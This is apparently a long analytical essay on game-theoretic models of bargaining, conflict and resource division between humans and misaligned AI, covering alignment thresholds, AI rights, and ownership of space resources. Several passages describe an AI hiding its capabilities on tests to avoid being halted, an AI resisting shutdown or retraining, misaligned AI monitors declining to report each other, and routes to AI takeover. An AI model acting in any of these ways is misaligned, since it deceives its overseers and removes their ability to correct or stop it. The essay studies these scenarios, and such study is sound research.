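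Competition between AIs would help humans, because the AIs would bid for human labour until humans received its full value. But that value is at most $1-\theta$, which falls to zero as the AIs become independent. Copies of one model might also bargain as a single buyer instead of competing.

Humans have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail. A fully independent AI ($\theta = 1$) that doesn't care about them will leave them at or above their baseline only if $\gamma > x_h$. In the example, humans would need to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. If the damage they can do stays fixed while the AI's output grows a hundredfold, humans who could once destroy half its output can destroy only half a percent. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship that rests on this threat alone as mutualism, since the AI would be better off without humans.

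He finds similar limits in biology. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, the part of a cell that usually supplies its energy, after acquiring a pathway that made it unnecessary. The number of horses and mules in the United States collapsed once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. The domesticated animals that survive live largely on terms set by humans.

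Mohseni's test concerns living standards, and humans can pass it while controlling little. In the example, they pass with just over 10% of the resources. If the pool also included unclaimed galaxies, a far smaller share would restore past living standards. Humans who pass the test could therefore still be disenfranchised in Bales's sense.

### How much alignment would replace leverage

Once the AI is fully independent and humans cannot hurt it, only its concern for them can keep them above their baseline. Giving humans the share $x_h$ reduces the AI's output by $\kappa x_h$, which it weights by $1-\alpha$. In return it gets a human payoff of $b_H$, which it weights by $\alpha$. The exchange is worthwhile to the AI only if $\alpha b_H \ge (1-\alpha)\kappa x_h$, so the required alignment $\alpha^*$ satisfies

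$$\alpha^* \ge \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b_H}.$$

| Capability $\kappa$ | Bound if humans always need $x_h = 0.1$ | Bound if $s$ rises in step with $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.61 |

The middle column illustrates Mohseni's main warning that almost perfect alignment becomes necessary as AI grows more capable. In the right-hand column, AI makes human resources more productive at the same rate as its own, so $\kappa x_h$ stays at 1 and the bound doesn't change. The bound follows from the definition of mutualism and holds for any method of bargaining. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the exact requirement is higher, at 0.73 instead of 0.61 when $\kappa = 10$.

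These figures depend on the model's units for the two payoffs, so 0.994 doesn't mean "99.4% aligned" in any ordinary sense. The ratio of the two weights shows the change more clearly. The AI must value a unit of human payoff about 1.6 times as much as a unit of its own output at $\kappa = 10$, and about 158 times as much at $\kappa = 1{,}000$.

The increase comes from Mohseni's premise of insatiable goals. Suppose an AI values every paperclip equally, however many it has, and better technology lets it make 1,000 paperclips from a tonne of steel instead of 10. Leaving that tonne to humans now means giving up 1,000 paperclips instead of 10, though the steel may do no more for humans than before. Now suppose a second AI cares about what fraction of all possible paperclips it makes. It also wants every tonne of steel, but a tonne is worth no more to it when its technology improves. The argument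 that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources applies to both AIs, so it can't show that an AI gives up more by leaving resources to humans as technology improves. Mohseni states that part of the premise as a separate assumption.

The results depend heavily on whether the value of the AI's goal grows with capability. Among the combinations with high independence, high bargaining power and a high human cost of conflict, the median required alignment was 0.984 when the value grew and 0.511 when it didn't. Without that growth, all of these combinations required less than 0.9.

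An AI would also leave humans no worse off if it could get everything it wanted without affecting what they have. In the model, $\delta$ would then be zero, and humans would keep their baseline even if bargaining failed. Mohseni accepts this but expects an AI with insatiable goals to want the resources humans use.

If people value the ability to correct the AI as well as resources, the AI must be partly aligned before it will accept correction, even if its goal is easy to satisfy. If the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely, Mohseni's formula puts the required alignment at $\rho/(\rho+c)$, where $\rho$ is the probability that humans use full control to correct the AI and $c$ is the weight they put on control. Better oversight therefore requires a more aligned AI. With $c = 0.3$, the required alignment is 0.25 if the probability of correction is 10%, and 0.75 if it is 90%.

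An AI may also learn to care about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as people's reported satisfaction. Suppose its alignment is 0.65, but only half of what it cares about tracks actual welfare. Its effective alignment in the bargain is then about 0.48, below the 0.61 needed at $\kappa = 10$.

### Selection among AI systems

So far the AI has been one party with one level of alignment. In practice, developers would copy, modify and retire many versions, and some would spread faster than others. Mohseni assumes that each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves humans a share $x_a$ and keeps the rest. A misaligned variant keeps everything unless monitors catch it, which happens with probability $q$ and costs it a fraction $\sigma$ of its resources. If $z$ is the misaligned fraction of the population, it changes at the rate

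$$\dot{z} = z(1-z)(x_a - \sigma q).$$

Misaligned variants spread if the expected penalty $\sigma q$ is smaller than the share that aligned variants give away. As in Carlsmith's worry about whether good values can compete, giving resources away slows growth, but here penalties on misaligned variants can offset this disadvantage.

Suppose the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, and misaligned ones don't report each other. Detection then falls as misaligned variants spread, so that $q = q_0(1-z)$. If $\sigma q_0 > x_a$, there is a tipping point at

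$$z^\dagger = 1 - \frac{x_a}{\sigma q_0}.$$

Misaligned variants take over if their share of the population exceeds a tipping point, and otherwise die out. If aligned variants give away a tenth of their resources, caught variants lose half of theirs, and monitors initially catch 80% of offenders, the tipping point is 75%. If more capable AIs are harder to catch and the initial detection rate falls to 25%, the tipping point drops to 20%. If the detection rate starts below 20%, even a single misaligned variant can start a takeover.

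Mohseni counts it as a penalty when a developer retires a misaligned model or a customer stops using one. The result therefore doesn't show that market competition favours misalignment, which would happen only if developers and customers punished it too little. Nobody has measured $\sigma$ or $q$ for such a population.

A few well-aligned AIs could not easily make up for the less aligned ones. When several AIs care about people, each benefits from the others' generosity and would rather the others did the giving. In equilibrium, an AI gives something only if every AI that cares more gives all it has. The generous AIs then grow more slowly, and if at least one AI with resources is less aligned than a single AI would need to be, the human share eventually falls to the baseline level or below.

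### Which humans keep leverage

An AI's dependence on human labour doesn't give every worker bargaining power. Suppose an AI cannot function without a certain input, and several identical groups of people can supply it. If one group asks for more than its disagreement payoff (what it would have if talks failed), another can offer to do the work for slightly less. The groups undercut each other until the chosen supplier gets only its disagreement payoff, which is below its baseline. Suppliers keep their leverage only if they cannot be replaced or if they bargain together, as a union or cartel does.

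In the toy world, this separates B from C. Mohseni computes an example in which an elite of 5% of the population controls something the AI needs, such as chips and data centres. Even with no alignment, the elite stays above its baseline until $\theta$ passes 0.92. The rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above its baseline when $\theta$ is 0.5. Average human welfare can therefore look safe while most people have fallen below their baseline.

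The gap is this large because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power than the elite and a much higher cost of conflict. With the elite's values for these two parameters, the majority would also need no alignment at $\theta = 0.5$. The direction of the result is more secure than the figures. If a government tries to control AI by controlling chips, whoever controls the chips has the leverage, and everyone else has to rely on that group's goodwill.

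### Promises from a side that is getting stronger

Both sides can prefer an agreement to war and still fail to agree. The political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons in 1995: each side has private information about its own strength and a motive to exaggerate it, and some promises are not credible. Robert Powell later developed the second reason, the commitment problem, for cases where power is shifting.

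Suppose humans and an AI divide a pool worth 1 in each of two periods. Humans would have an 80% chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 20% chance in the second. War destroys a fifth of what is at stake, and whoever wins a war in the first period controls the pool in both. Fighting in the first period therefore gives humans an expected payoff of $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1.28$.

If humans wait, the most the AI can offer them in the first period is the whole pool, worth 1. In the second period, war would be worth 0.16 to humans and 0.64 to the AI, and an equal split of the remaining 0.2 would give humans 0.26. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.26 to humans, so they attack. If the AI could bind itself to leave humans 0.7 in each period, they would get 1.4 and the AI would get 0.6, compared with the 0.32 it expects from an early war. But the promise isn't credible, because once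 the AI is strong, it has no reason to give humans more than they can then demand. An AI that foresees the attack may strike first.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that Fearon's two reasons create a significant risk of pre-emptive war between states before one of them develops superintelligence. If so, the commitment problem could start a war between human factions before any AI is strong enough to bargain for itself.

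In Mohseni's version, humans halt the transition to more capable AI instead of attacking. They do so whenever the later bargain would give them less than they have now, which is wasteful if both sides could have gained from continuing. Enough alignment prevents wasteful halts because humans can expect good terms later, but moderate alignment can make them more common. In his worked example, humans halt wastefully in 65% of the possible later situations if the AI has no alignment, in 86% if its alignment is 0.8, and in none if it is above 0.998. The rate is higher at 0.8 because the AI gives humans such a good deal in the first period that they have more to lose by continuing.

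To halt at the right moment, humans need to know how capable the AI has become. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to underperform on tests, even if it is aligned. Suppose continued operation is worth 10 to the AI and evaluators detect half of all attempts to hide ability. The AI will then hide its ability as long as doing so costs it less than 5. Concealment in this model reveals nothing about whether the AI is misaligned, so Mohseni advises against making the decision to halt depend on capability alone. (The result assumes that highly capable AIs are not too common, since otherwise humans would not trust a low test score.)

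A binding agreement would help only if humans and the AI made it early. Later, the AI would have more bargaining power and might be able to outwit whoever enforced the terms.

### Why humans and AI might fight anyway

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both of Fearon's problems could be unusually severe between humans and AI. If each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the pool, each expects to get 56% of the pool by fighting. No division can give both sides that much, so there is no agreement both would accept.

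Goldstein has several reasons to expect such disagreements. A test score can't be converted into a probability of military victory. Humans and AI have never fought a war, and nobody knows how weapons designed for use against people would work against software. The two sides may also interpret the same evidence differently, and people who think of AI as just a tool may see no need to bargain with it.

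Goldstein's argument about shifting power depends on how AI systems improve. More data and computing power make them more capable, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may eventually improve themselves. Jumps are especially dangerous because they don't leave time to adjust the terms, as a gradual shift would. Some concessions would themselves shift power. An AI that agrees to have an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and humans become weaker if they let an AI improve itself. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whichever side holds it.

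A war between humans and AI might also be hard to limit. Human enemies often limit their wars using what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. These lines work best when they protect something on both sides. AI systems may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

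Goldstein's remedies follow from these causes. Developers could measure AI capabilities better and limit how quickly they grow. Governments could let AI systems take part in democratic politics, or give them a territory, such as Antarctica, so that any conflict would have a border. Giving them a territory would be an unusual settlement because humans would hand over some resources before anyone had taken them. These remedies are aimed more at preventing war than at deciding how resources are divided. Even with full information and credible commitments, an agreement could leave humans with very little if they were unlikely to win a war.

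Goldstein confines the analysis to AI with roughly human levels of power. Against a vastly stronger AI, $w$ is close to 1 and $L$ is close to 0, so the only agreements both sides would accept give the AI almost everything.

### Trade and legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could make peace more valuable than war by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. At present, an AI is its developer's property. The company has a reason to shut down or retrain a misaligned system, and the system has a reason to stop it. They describe the resulting conflict with invented payoffs:

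| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would have done better if neither had attacked. Threats of punishment don't deter the AI, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

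Salib and Goldstein model a law against deleting AIs as a transfer. Humans still put the AI to work for their own purposes, but now the AI gets 1,500 if it obeys and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to war, which would give it 1,000, and humans prefer it to leaving the AI alone. But the peace is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI the 1,000 it needs and still keep the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would honour a right that makes them poorer.

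Contracts are different because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. But no court could enforce a promise between humans and AI never to overthrow each other, because the winner would control the courts. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on a long series of small trades, whose total value can exceed what either side could seize today. In the table above, peace becomes stable once future trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from leaving the other alone.

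Mutual attack also remains stable in this simple calculation, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Trade makes peace possible, but each side must also expect the other to choose peace. Salib and Goldstein think law can help with this too, by giving both sides a focal point. Rights would also make punishment effective, because an AI that owns something could lose it.

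The same rights would let AI systems build up wealth. If their wealth grew faster than that of human owners, peaceful trade would gradually shift shares towards them, as in the growth models, and might make them less dependent on humans. Salib and Goldstein consider the danger that AIs would use their rights to gain power, but conclude that it is smaller than it seems because the incentives to cooperate would remain strong.

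Mohseni replies that these incentives fade. Contract and property rights prevent conflict only while an AI gains more from continued trade than from breaking the rules, and the gains from trade fall to zero as $\theta$ approaches 1. If the law still binds the AI once those gains are gone, something else must be enforcing it. Mohseni thinks this would have to be either another AI, in which case it matters how much that AI cares about humans, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

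This reply only partly conflicts with Salib and Goldstein, who write about moderately powerful AI and explicitly set aside systems that could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it. The remaining dispute is about how long the middle period lasts before AI stops needing humans. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human labour worth buying long after AI is better at every task, whereas Mohseni assumes that independence rises with capability. He doesn't prove this, and he allows that a steady supply of new tasks for humans could keep $\theta$ below 1. Neither side measures $\theta$.

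Mohseni's claim about enforcers also does not account for Assadi's argument that AIs might protect human property to keep their own property safe. Such enforcers would not need to care about humans, but they would have to make a thief lose more than it gains. If an independent AI could gain a tenth of all resources by taking what humans need, the other AIs would have to be able and willing to make it lose more than a tenth of what it could produce.

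## Unclaimed resources: who is counted as having them

In the bargaining example, B (the small group that controls AI companies) and C (everyone else) settled with the misaligned AI for 42 of the 100 units. They were counted as losers because they would have had all 100 if the AI had never existed. But they own only 0.99 units, and the 100 includes 99 units that nobody owns.

Suppose instead that A, the misaligned AI, leaves all human property alone, claims 90% of the unclaimed units and lets humans have the other 10%. A ends with 89.11 units. Humans end with 10.89, which is eleven times what they own today. Whether A has taken anything from them depends on how many of the unclaimed units were theirs to lose. If $h$ is the fraction credited to humans at the start, their loss in units is

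$$99h - 9.9,$$

and a negative result is a gain.

### Four ways to count the same takeover

| Who has the unclaimed units at the start | Credited to humans | Humans get | Human loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity as a whole | 99 | 9.9 | 89.1 |
| No one | 0 | 9.9 | None (a gain of 9.9) |
| Present owners, in proportion to wealth | 98.01 | 9.9 | 88.11 |
| Each party has what it would have obtained without the takeover (for humans, half) | 49.5 | 9.9 | 39.6 |

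**Humanity as a whole.** Writers who call the reachable universe humanity's "cosmic endowment" count it as humanity's already, since an endowment belongs to someone. This way of counting gives only a total for the species. If B gets all 9.9 of the leftover units, humanity's loss is still 89.1, even though B is now 111 times as rich as before and C has gained nothing.

Unclaimed resources can be counted as belonging to no one. The Roman jurist Gaius held that a thing without an owner goes to whoever takes it first, a rule lawyers call first possession. On this count, an AI that took the rest of the Milky Way and left people the Earth, as in Bales's example, would have taken nothing from anyone. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes a danger this count leaves out. A country or company that seized resources in space might gain a billion times the energy that sunlight brings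 to Earth, and could then outgrow and dominate everyone else without military action. In the toy world, A would hold eight times as much as all humans together, so the humans' property might not stay safe for long.

**Present owners.** *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that leads to counting present owners as having the unclaimed resources. According to the argument, once AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, all capital grows at the same rate, so people's shares of today's wealth become their shares of the resources in space. This is a forecast of who will get the resources, but it becomes a way of counting losses when shareholders regard the galaxies as already theirs.

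For most people, it matters a lot whether humanity's claim is divided equally or by wealth. Divided equally, Ord's 20 billion galaxies come to 2.5 for each of 8 billion people. If the world's wealth is about \$500 trillion, dividing them by wealth gives one galaxy for every \$25,000, so a billionaire gets 40,000 galaxies and someone who owns nothing gets none.

A division by wealth also needs a date, because wealth could change quickly. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a scenario with returns of a thousandfold a year and a basic income of \$50,000. Someone who invests half of it has \$25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spends it all has only the next payment. The result also depends on whether wealth is counted by ownership or control. If it is counted by control, and A already controls half of C's wealth, as in the earlier example of shareholders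 who can no longer dismiss an AI management, A holds 46% of present wealth and the human loss falls from 88.11 units to 43.56.

*Dos Capital* lists the assumptions behind the prediction that today's investors will own galaxies. One is that everyone respects private property claims indefinitely and at unlimited scale. *On Owning Galaxies* rejects this assumption because AIs might respect only each other's property.

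An equal division can turn into a division by wealth if people are free to sell. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China manage the arrival of advanced AI together. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, the scenario's epilogue distributes claims to space widely but lets people trade them, so the rich end up with other people's galaxies. The critique compares this to Russia in the 1990s, where citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. It proposes that nobody be allowed to sell, lease or borrow against their claims for a thousand years. This would also prevent some trades that would benefit both sides.

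A rich AI could buy claims in the same market. If it bought 90% of them from willing sellers, it would control most of the universe without stealing anything.

**What each party would have obtained.** This count avoids the question of ownership. The human half in the table might represent a 50% chance of obtaining everything. But it is hard to say what would have happened without the takeover. Suppose two misaligned AIs are each ready to take the same 89.1 units, and one acts first. If it hadn't, the other would have taken them, so by this comparison humans lost nothing from the first AI's takeover. Yet without either AI, humans would have had 49.5 units instead of 9.9. Measuring that loss requires a comparison with a world that has neither AI.

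### Nesov on giving away the endowment

The forum writer Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that humanity would be giving away the cosmic endowment by building AI soon. Humans are the only intelligent beings known to be in a position to claim it. Aliens might claim some of it too, but Nesov expects any civilisation to reach the limits of technology long before it finishes spreading. Neither side would then have better technology where their territories met, and humanity could still claim a good part of the reachable universe.

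Unlike alien rivals, AI starts from the same planet as humanity. It would not help Earth's settlers win more territory from aliens, because the settlers' technology at the border would be equally good whatever role humans had among them. Any resources AI keeps therefore come out of the share humanity could have had.

This conclusion assumes both that humanity has a claim to the stars and that it would otherwise have reached them. For the second assumption, Nesov relies on the long wait mentioned earlier. At Ord's rate of loss, humanity would lose only about 0.00002 units by waiting 1,000 years. Humanity might destroy itself in the meantime, but Nesov replies that nearly all the serious dangers on that timescale are human-made. A world able to enforce a long pause on AI could probably control those as well. If so, $h$ is close to 1 and the loss is close to 89 units.

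The argument's weak point is the pause. Nesov plausibly argues that arranging one would be evidence that humanity could manage its other problems, but that doesn't make a pause likely. A reply under the essay, apparently by Nesov, puts the chance that humanity captures a significant part of the endowment at perhaps 2%. If that meant a 2% chance of all 99 units, someone who thought the only realistic alternative to this AI was another one like it might credit humans with an expected 1.98 units, and A would have left them 7.92 more than that. The two baselines differ because one is based on what humanity could do and the other on what it will probably do.

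A commenter asks why intelligent beings must always want more, when many human traditions praise restraint. Another participant replies that the restrained part of a population probably could not hold back the rest, and would be outnumbered by them. If humanity would never have settled other galaxies, it loses nothing on the fourth count when an AI settles them, but if humanity owns those galaxies, it loses them even if it never wanted them.

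### Locke and Nozick on taking what nobody owns

The best-known account of how unowned things become property is in Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). The chapter on property in the *Second Treatise* starts from the belief that God gave the earth to mankind in common, but that each person owns their own body and labour. Someone who takes a thing out of its natural state mixes their labour with it and so owns it. Locke argues that a man who gathers acorns in the forest doesn't need everyone's consent, because he would starve waiting for it.

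Locke says that people may take unclaimed resources only if there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others", a condition philosophers call the proviso. He also says that they may take only as much as they can use before it spoils.

By this standard, nobody owns a distant galaxy today, because nobody has done any work there. Being rich on Earth or intending to go there gives no claim to it. An AI that arrived first and started building could become the owner if it met the conditions. In the toy world, A leaves humans 9.9 units, ten times what they now own. That is plenty if "enough" means enough to live well. But if "as good" means that others can take as much as A did, A has broken the condition, since it took nine times what it left. Locke's examples don't show which reading is right, because a man who gathers acorns in a large forest leaves plenty on either one.

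In space, the rule against spoilage has the odd effect of favoring claimants who use resources quickly. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, so a claimant who reserved a galaxy for use in a billion years would waste a great deal of energy. An AI that wanted to turn everything into paperclips would have little trouble obeying the rule, while humans who wanted to keep most galaxies untouched until they had decided what to do with them would break it.

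Robert Nozick reworked Locke's theory in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that mixing labour with something is enough to make it one's own. He asked whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make the sea his or just waste the juice. He also asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. Locke's theory doesn't settle this, so it leaves open whether an AI whose probe lands on one rock would own only that rock or the whole galaxy, with its billions of stars.

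Nozick also saw a problem with a strict reading of the proviso. In a finite world, somebody eventually takes the last piece and leaves nothing for the next person. If that is wrong, then the previous taker did wrong by leaving only one piece, and so on back to the first taker. He therefore adopted a weaker condition, under which a person may take an unowned thing if nobody ends up worse off than if everyone had stayed free to use it. The taker may meet this condition by compensating those who would otherwise lose. On this view, nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever they like.

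For galaxies, the result of applying the weaker condition depends on how far ahead one looks. Nobody uses distant galaxies now, so nobody would be worse off this year or this century if an AI claimed all 99 units. Over a million years, humans might have used a large part of them. If they would have used half while everything stayed open to anyone, the AI owes them the difference, and Nozick's condition gives the same loss of 39.6 units as the table's last row.

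The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick compared private ownership with only one alternative, when other people might have taken the resource themselves or everyone might have owned it jointly. C could make a similar complaint in the toy world. If B would have claimed the unclaimed units had A not done so, A's claim may leave C no worse off. But C would have been much better off if everyone had shared them.

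### Common ownership, future people and AI systems

"Common ownership" can mean several things. If the stars are an open commons, anyone may use them and nobody may shut others out, so an AI that mined one asteroid without asking would do no wrong. If humanity owns them jointly, the same mining would be wrong, because any use requires the consent of all 8 billion people. Some philosophers, such as Hillel Steiner, instead give each person a right to an equal share of natural resources or of their value.

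Unlike Locke's labour theory, joint ownership and equal shares can give people a claim to places they have never visited. It is harder to explain why the claim should belong to humans in particular. Locke's starting point doesn't supply a reason, because the verse he cites, Psalm 115:16, gives humans the earth but reserves the heavens for God. If humans have a claim because they could reach these places, then what they own depends on how fast their spacecraft are, and aliens who could reach the same galaxy would have the same claim.

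A right to a place nobody has reached is also hard to enforce. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* warns that if defence has the advantage in space, outsiders may be unable to stop even enormous cruelty in a system already settled by others. A legal owner who arrived after the settlers may be equally unable to enforce their claim.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* assumes a population of 8 billion people born before advanced AI and 92 billion born after it. If all 100 billion have equal claims, the people alive today are entitled to 7.92 of the 99 unclaimed units. A leaves 9.9 units. If people alive today receive all of that, they lose nothing, and the whole loss falls on people who don't yet exist.

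Whether such people can have claims is disputed. A takeover would change who is born, so most people born afterwards would never have existed without it and could not say that it made them poorer. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. If the takeover prevented the 92 billion from being born, none of them would exist to make a claim. One solution is to assign the claim to humanity as a continuing whole, as Nesov does with the "future of humanity". Another is to leave most resources unassigned for later generations. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* suggests dividing only the first 1,000 light-years now, which is about two parts in $10^{22}$ of the volume Ord considers reachable.

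**AI systems.** In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) treats autonomous AI as property that needs an owner. If the AI is traceable to its creator, Fagan would usually apply accession, which assigns a thing to the owner of what it is connected to. Cloud software with no traceable owner would go to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody of it. Fagan's main concern is ownerless software that earns money and pays no tax.

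If the same approach covered everything an AI obtained in space, A's 89.1 units would legally belong to whoever owned A, probably B. Humans would then have title to the entire pool but control about a tenth of it. First possession would not help humans either, because it depends on someone being able to capture the AI. Locke's theory allows a similar result. He counted the grass his horse had eaten and the turf his servant had cut as his own property, so an AI that counts as a horse or a servant would claim galaxies for its master. If an AI owns itself, as Locke thought every man does, it can claim them for itself.

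Equal shares are also hard to define because AI systems can copy themselves. If A ran 72 billion copies and each counted as a person alongside 8 billion humans, A would be entitled to exactly the 90% it took. If all the copies counted as one claimant, A would be entitled to about as much as one human, or 2.5 galaxies. In the discussion under *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a commenter raises the same problem about people who clone themselves, and the reply suggests treating clones as one entity. That works for exact copies, but it is less clear how to count a thousand AIs that began as copies and have since developed different goals.

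### What the Outer Space Treaty settles

International law partly settles who owns space. The *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, usually called the Outer Space Treaty, has been in force since October 1967, according to UNOOSA, the United Nations office for space affairs. Article II forbids "national appropriation" of space and everything in it, whether by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. The ban has no distance limit, so it covers other galaxies as well as the Moon.

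Article I of the Outer Space Treaty describes the exploration and use of space as "the province of all mankind" and requires that they benefit all countries. The phrase applies to these activities, and the treaty doesn't make humanity the owner of any star or planet. Article I also leaves all states free to explore and use space. The treaty is therefore closest to the view that no one owns these resources, though it adds a duty to benefit all countries without specifying what that duty involves.

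Article II refers only to national appropriation, and no other article mentions private title to land in space. This can be read as allowing companies to own land there even though states cannot. The opposing argument cites Article VI, which makes states responsible for what private bodies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise those bodies. A private title is worth little unless a state recognises and enforces it, and a state that did so for a piece of the Moon would arguably be appropriating it "by any other means".

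The treaty doesn't mention ownership of extracted materials either. A mining company could argue that Article I gives it the freedom to use space, and that taking ore is different from owning the ground. But a company that removes an asteroid load by load ends up with the whole asteroid, which looks much like appropriation by use. The Space Review's *Space mining* says it is unresolved whether extraction is legal and under what conditions. Since 2015, the United States has allowed its citizens to own the space resources they extract.

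Under Article VIII, people keep their ownership of objects they launch into space, including objects landed or constructed on a celestial body. A company that builds a factory on the Moon owns the factory, but Article VIII gives it no title to the ground underneath. This distinction would be hard to maintain for machines that build copies of themselves. If a probe turned an entire asteroid into more probes, its owner could claim to own all of them without having claimed the asteroid.

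A later treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979, goes further towards common ownership. O'Brien's *Beyond UNISPACE* quotes its aim of "equitable sharing" by all member states in the benefits from the Moon's resources. The agreement leaves the rules for states to negotiate later. It applies only within the solar system, and none of the three countries that have launched people into orbit has joined it.

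Neither treaty was written with a takeover in mind. While humans are in charge, an AI-run probe is legally under the control of the state that registered it, and a company that sends one needs that state's permission. Both rules assume the state can still give the probe orders. States can also leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice, so a state could withdraw before a probe it launched reached even the nearest star beyond the Sun.

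## How unclaimed resources get claimed

In practice, unclaimed resources go to whoever can reach them, build something there and keep others out. Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, divides the contest into three stages. In the first, someone may gain control of the Earth, either through the most powerful AI or through machines that build copies of themselves. If nobody does, the contest moves to the Sun's energy, and then to the galaxy's other stars. Stone guesses that the first stage settles about 70% of the long-term future and the second about 30%, which leaves almost nothing for the third.

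### The Sun

The Sun contains 99.8% of the solar system's mass and gives off nearly all its usable energy. The usual proposal for collecting that energy is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines would mine asteroids, turn the ore into collectors, and use the power to mine more. A swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's output would supply tens of billions of times the power humanity uses today.

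Such a swarm grows slowly at first and then very fast. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to build one from Mercury, 99% of the material arrives in the last 4 of 31 years. In Stone's simulation, the first mover's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years. A rival who noticed only then would need to start with 80 times the investment to match the first mover, for example \$40 billion against \$500 million.

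If two builders start with equal investments and double at the same rate, one with a lead of $L$ years and a doubling time of $D$ years is $2^{L/D}$ times as large as the other. Suppose they keep growing until they have taken all the sunlight. The leader's share is then

$$\frac{2^{L/D}}{1 + 2^{L/D}}.$$

| Doubling time | Leader's share with a one-year lead | With a five-year lead |
|---|---|---|
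| 5 years | 53% | 67% |
| 1 year | 67% | 97% |
| 3 months | 94% | over 99.99% |
| 1 month | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

The lead can become permanent once all the sunlight has been claimed. Until then, a follower with better machines can still catch up. Afterwards, it can only get more energy by buying it from the leader or fighting for it. The leader might also take sunlight the follower already uses, because collectors built closer to the Sun shade those further out. Stone expects this to start a race to build closer to the Sun, which ends when the machines can no longer get rid of their heat.

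The weak point of the argument is its assumption that one faction would have a lead. One commenter replies that a year's delay would be decisive, so no faction with the technology would wait that long. Stone suggests that a first mover could hide, since the collectors might be only millimetres thick and a builder could work on the far side of the Sun from Earth. But Stone gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and even then not for long. Another commenter thinks 20% is too high, because most of the necessary machines don't exist and developing them quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could keep secret.

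A third objection is that there may never be a separate contest for the Sun, because a country or AI that can outgrow everyone else on Earth would get the Sun too. Stone agrees that the second stage resembles that process, but thinks a weaker power could use this stage to overtake a stronger one by putting its effort into space while the stronger one was still expanding on Earth.

The United States may soon have a large lead in launch capacity. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), a podcast interview with the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson, considers how SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then keep rivals out of space. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Capacity to launch from Earth also matters less once a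 builder has factories in space, because most of the material it uses no longer has to be launched from Earth.

### When a head start wins, and when speed does

Stone thinks it is usually a mistake to skip the Sun and send a probe straight to another star. Suppose one party launches a rocket at 5% of the speed of light towards Alpha Centauri, about 4.3 light-years away. A second party spends 40 years building a swarm, then uses its power to launch a probe at 80% of light speed. The second probe passes the first about 2.1 light-years out, less than halfway there.

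In general, let the first probe travel at speed $v_1$ and let a faster one leave $h$ years later at speed $v_2$, with both speeds given as fractions of light speed. The faster probe draws level at the distance $d$ where $d/v_1 = h + d/v_2$, so

$$d = \frac{h\,v_1 v_2}{v_2 - v_1}.$$

With a ten-year delay, a probe at 0.99 of light speed overtakes one at 0.8 after about 42 light-years. One at 0.999 needs about 1,100 light-years to overtake one at 0.99. (The formula ignores the time probes take to speed up and slow down, and the expansion of the universe, which matters only on the way to distant galaxies.)

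Nothing travels faster than light, so setting $v_2 = 1$ gives the distance within which no pursuer can ever catch the first probe:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{h\,v_1}{1 - v_1}.$$

For each year of head start, a fleet travelling at 0.99 of light speed can stay ahead of any faster rival for at least 99 light-years. A ten-year head start therefore secures everything within 990 light-years, on the order of ten million stars. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so a slightly faster fleet that left ten years later could still take more than 99.9% of the galaxy.

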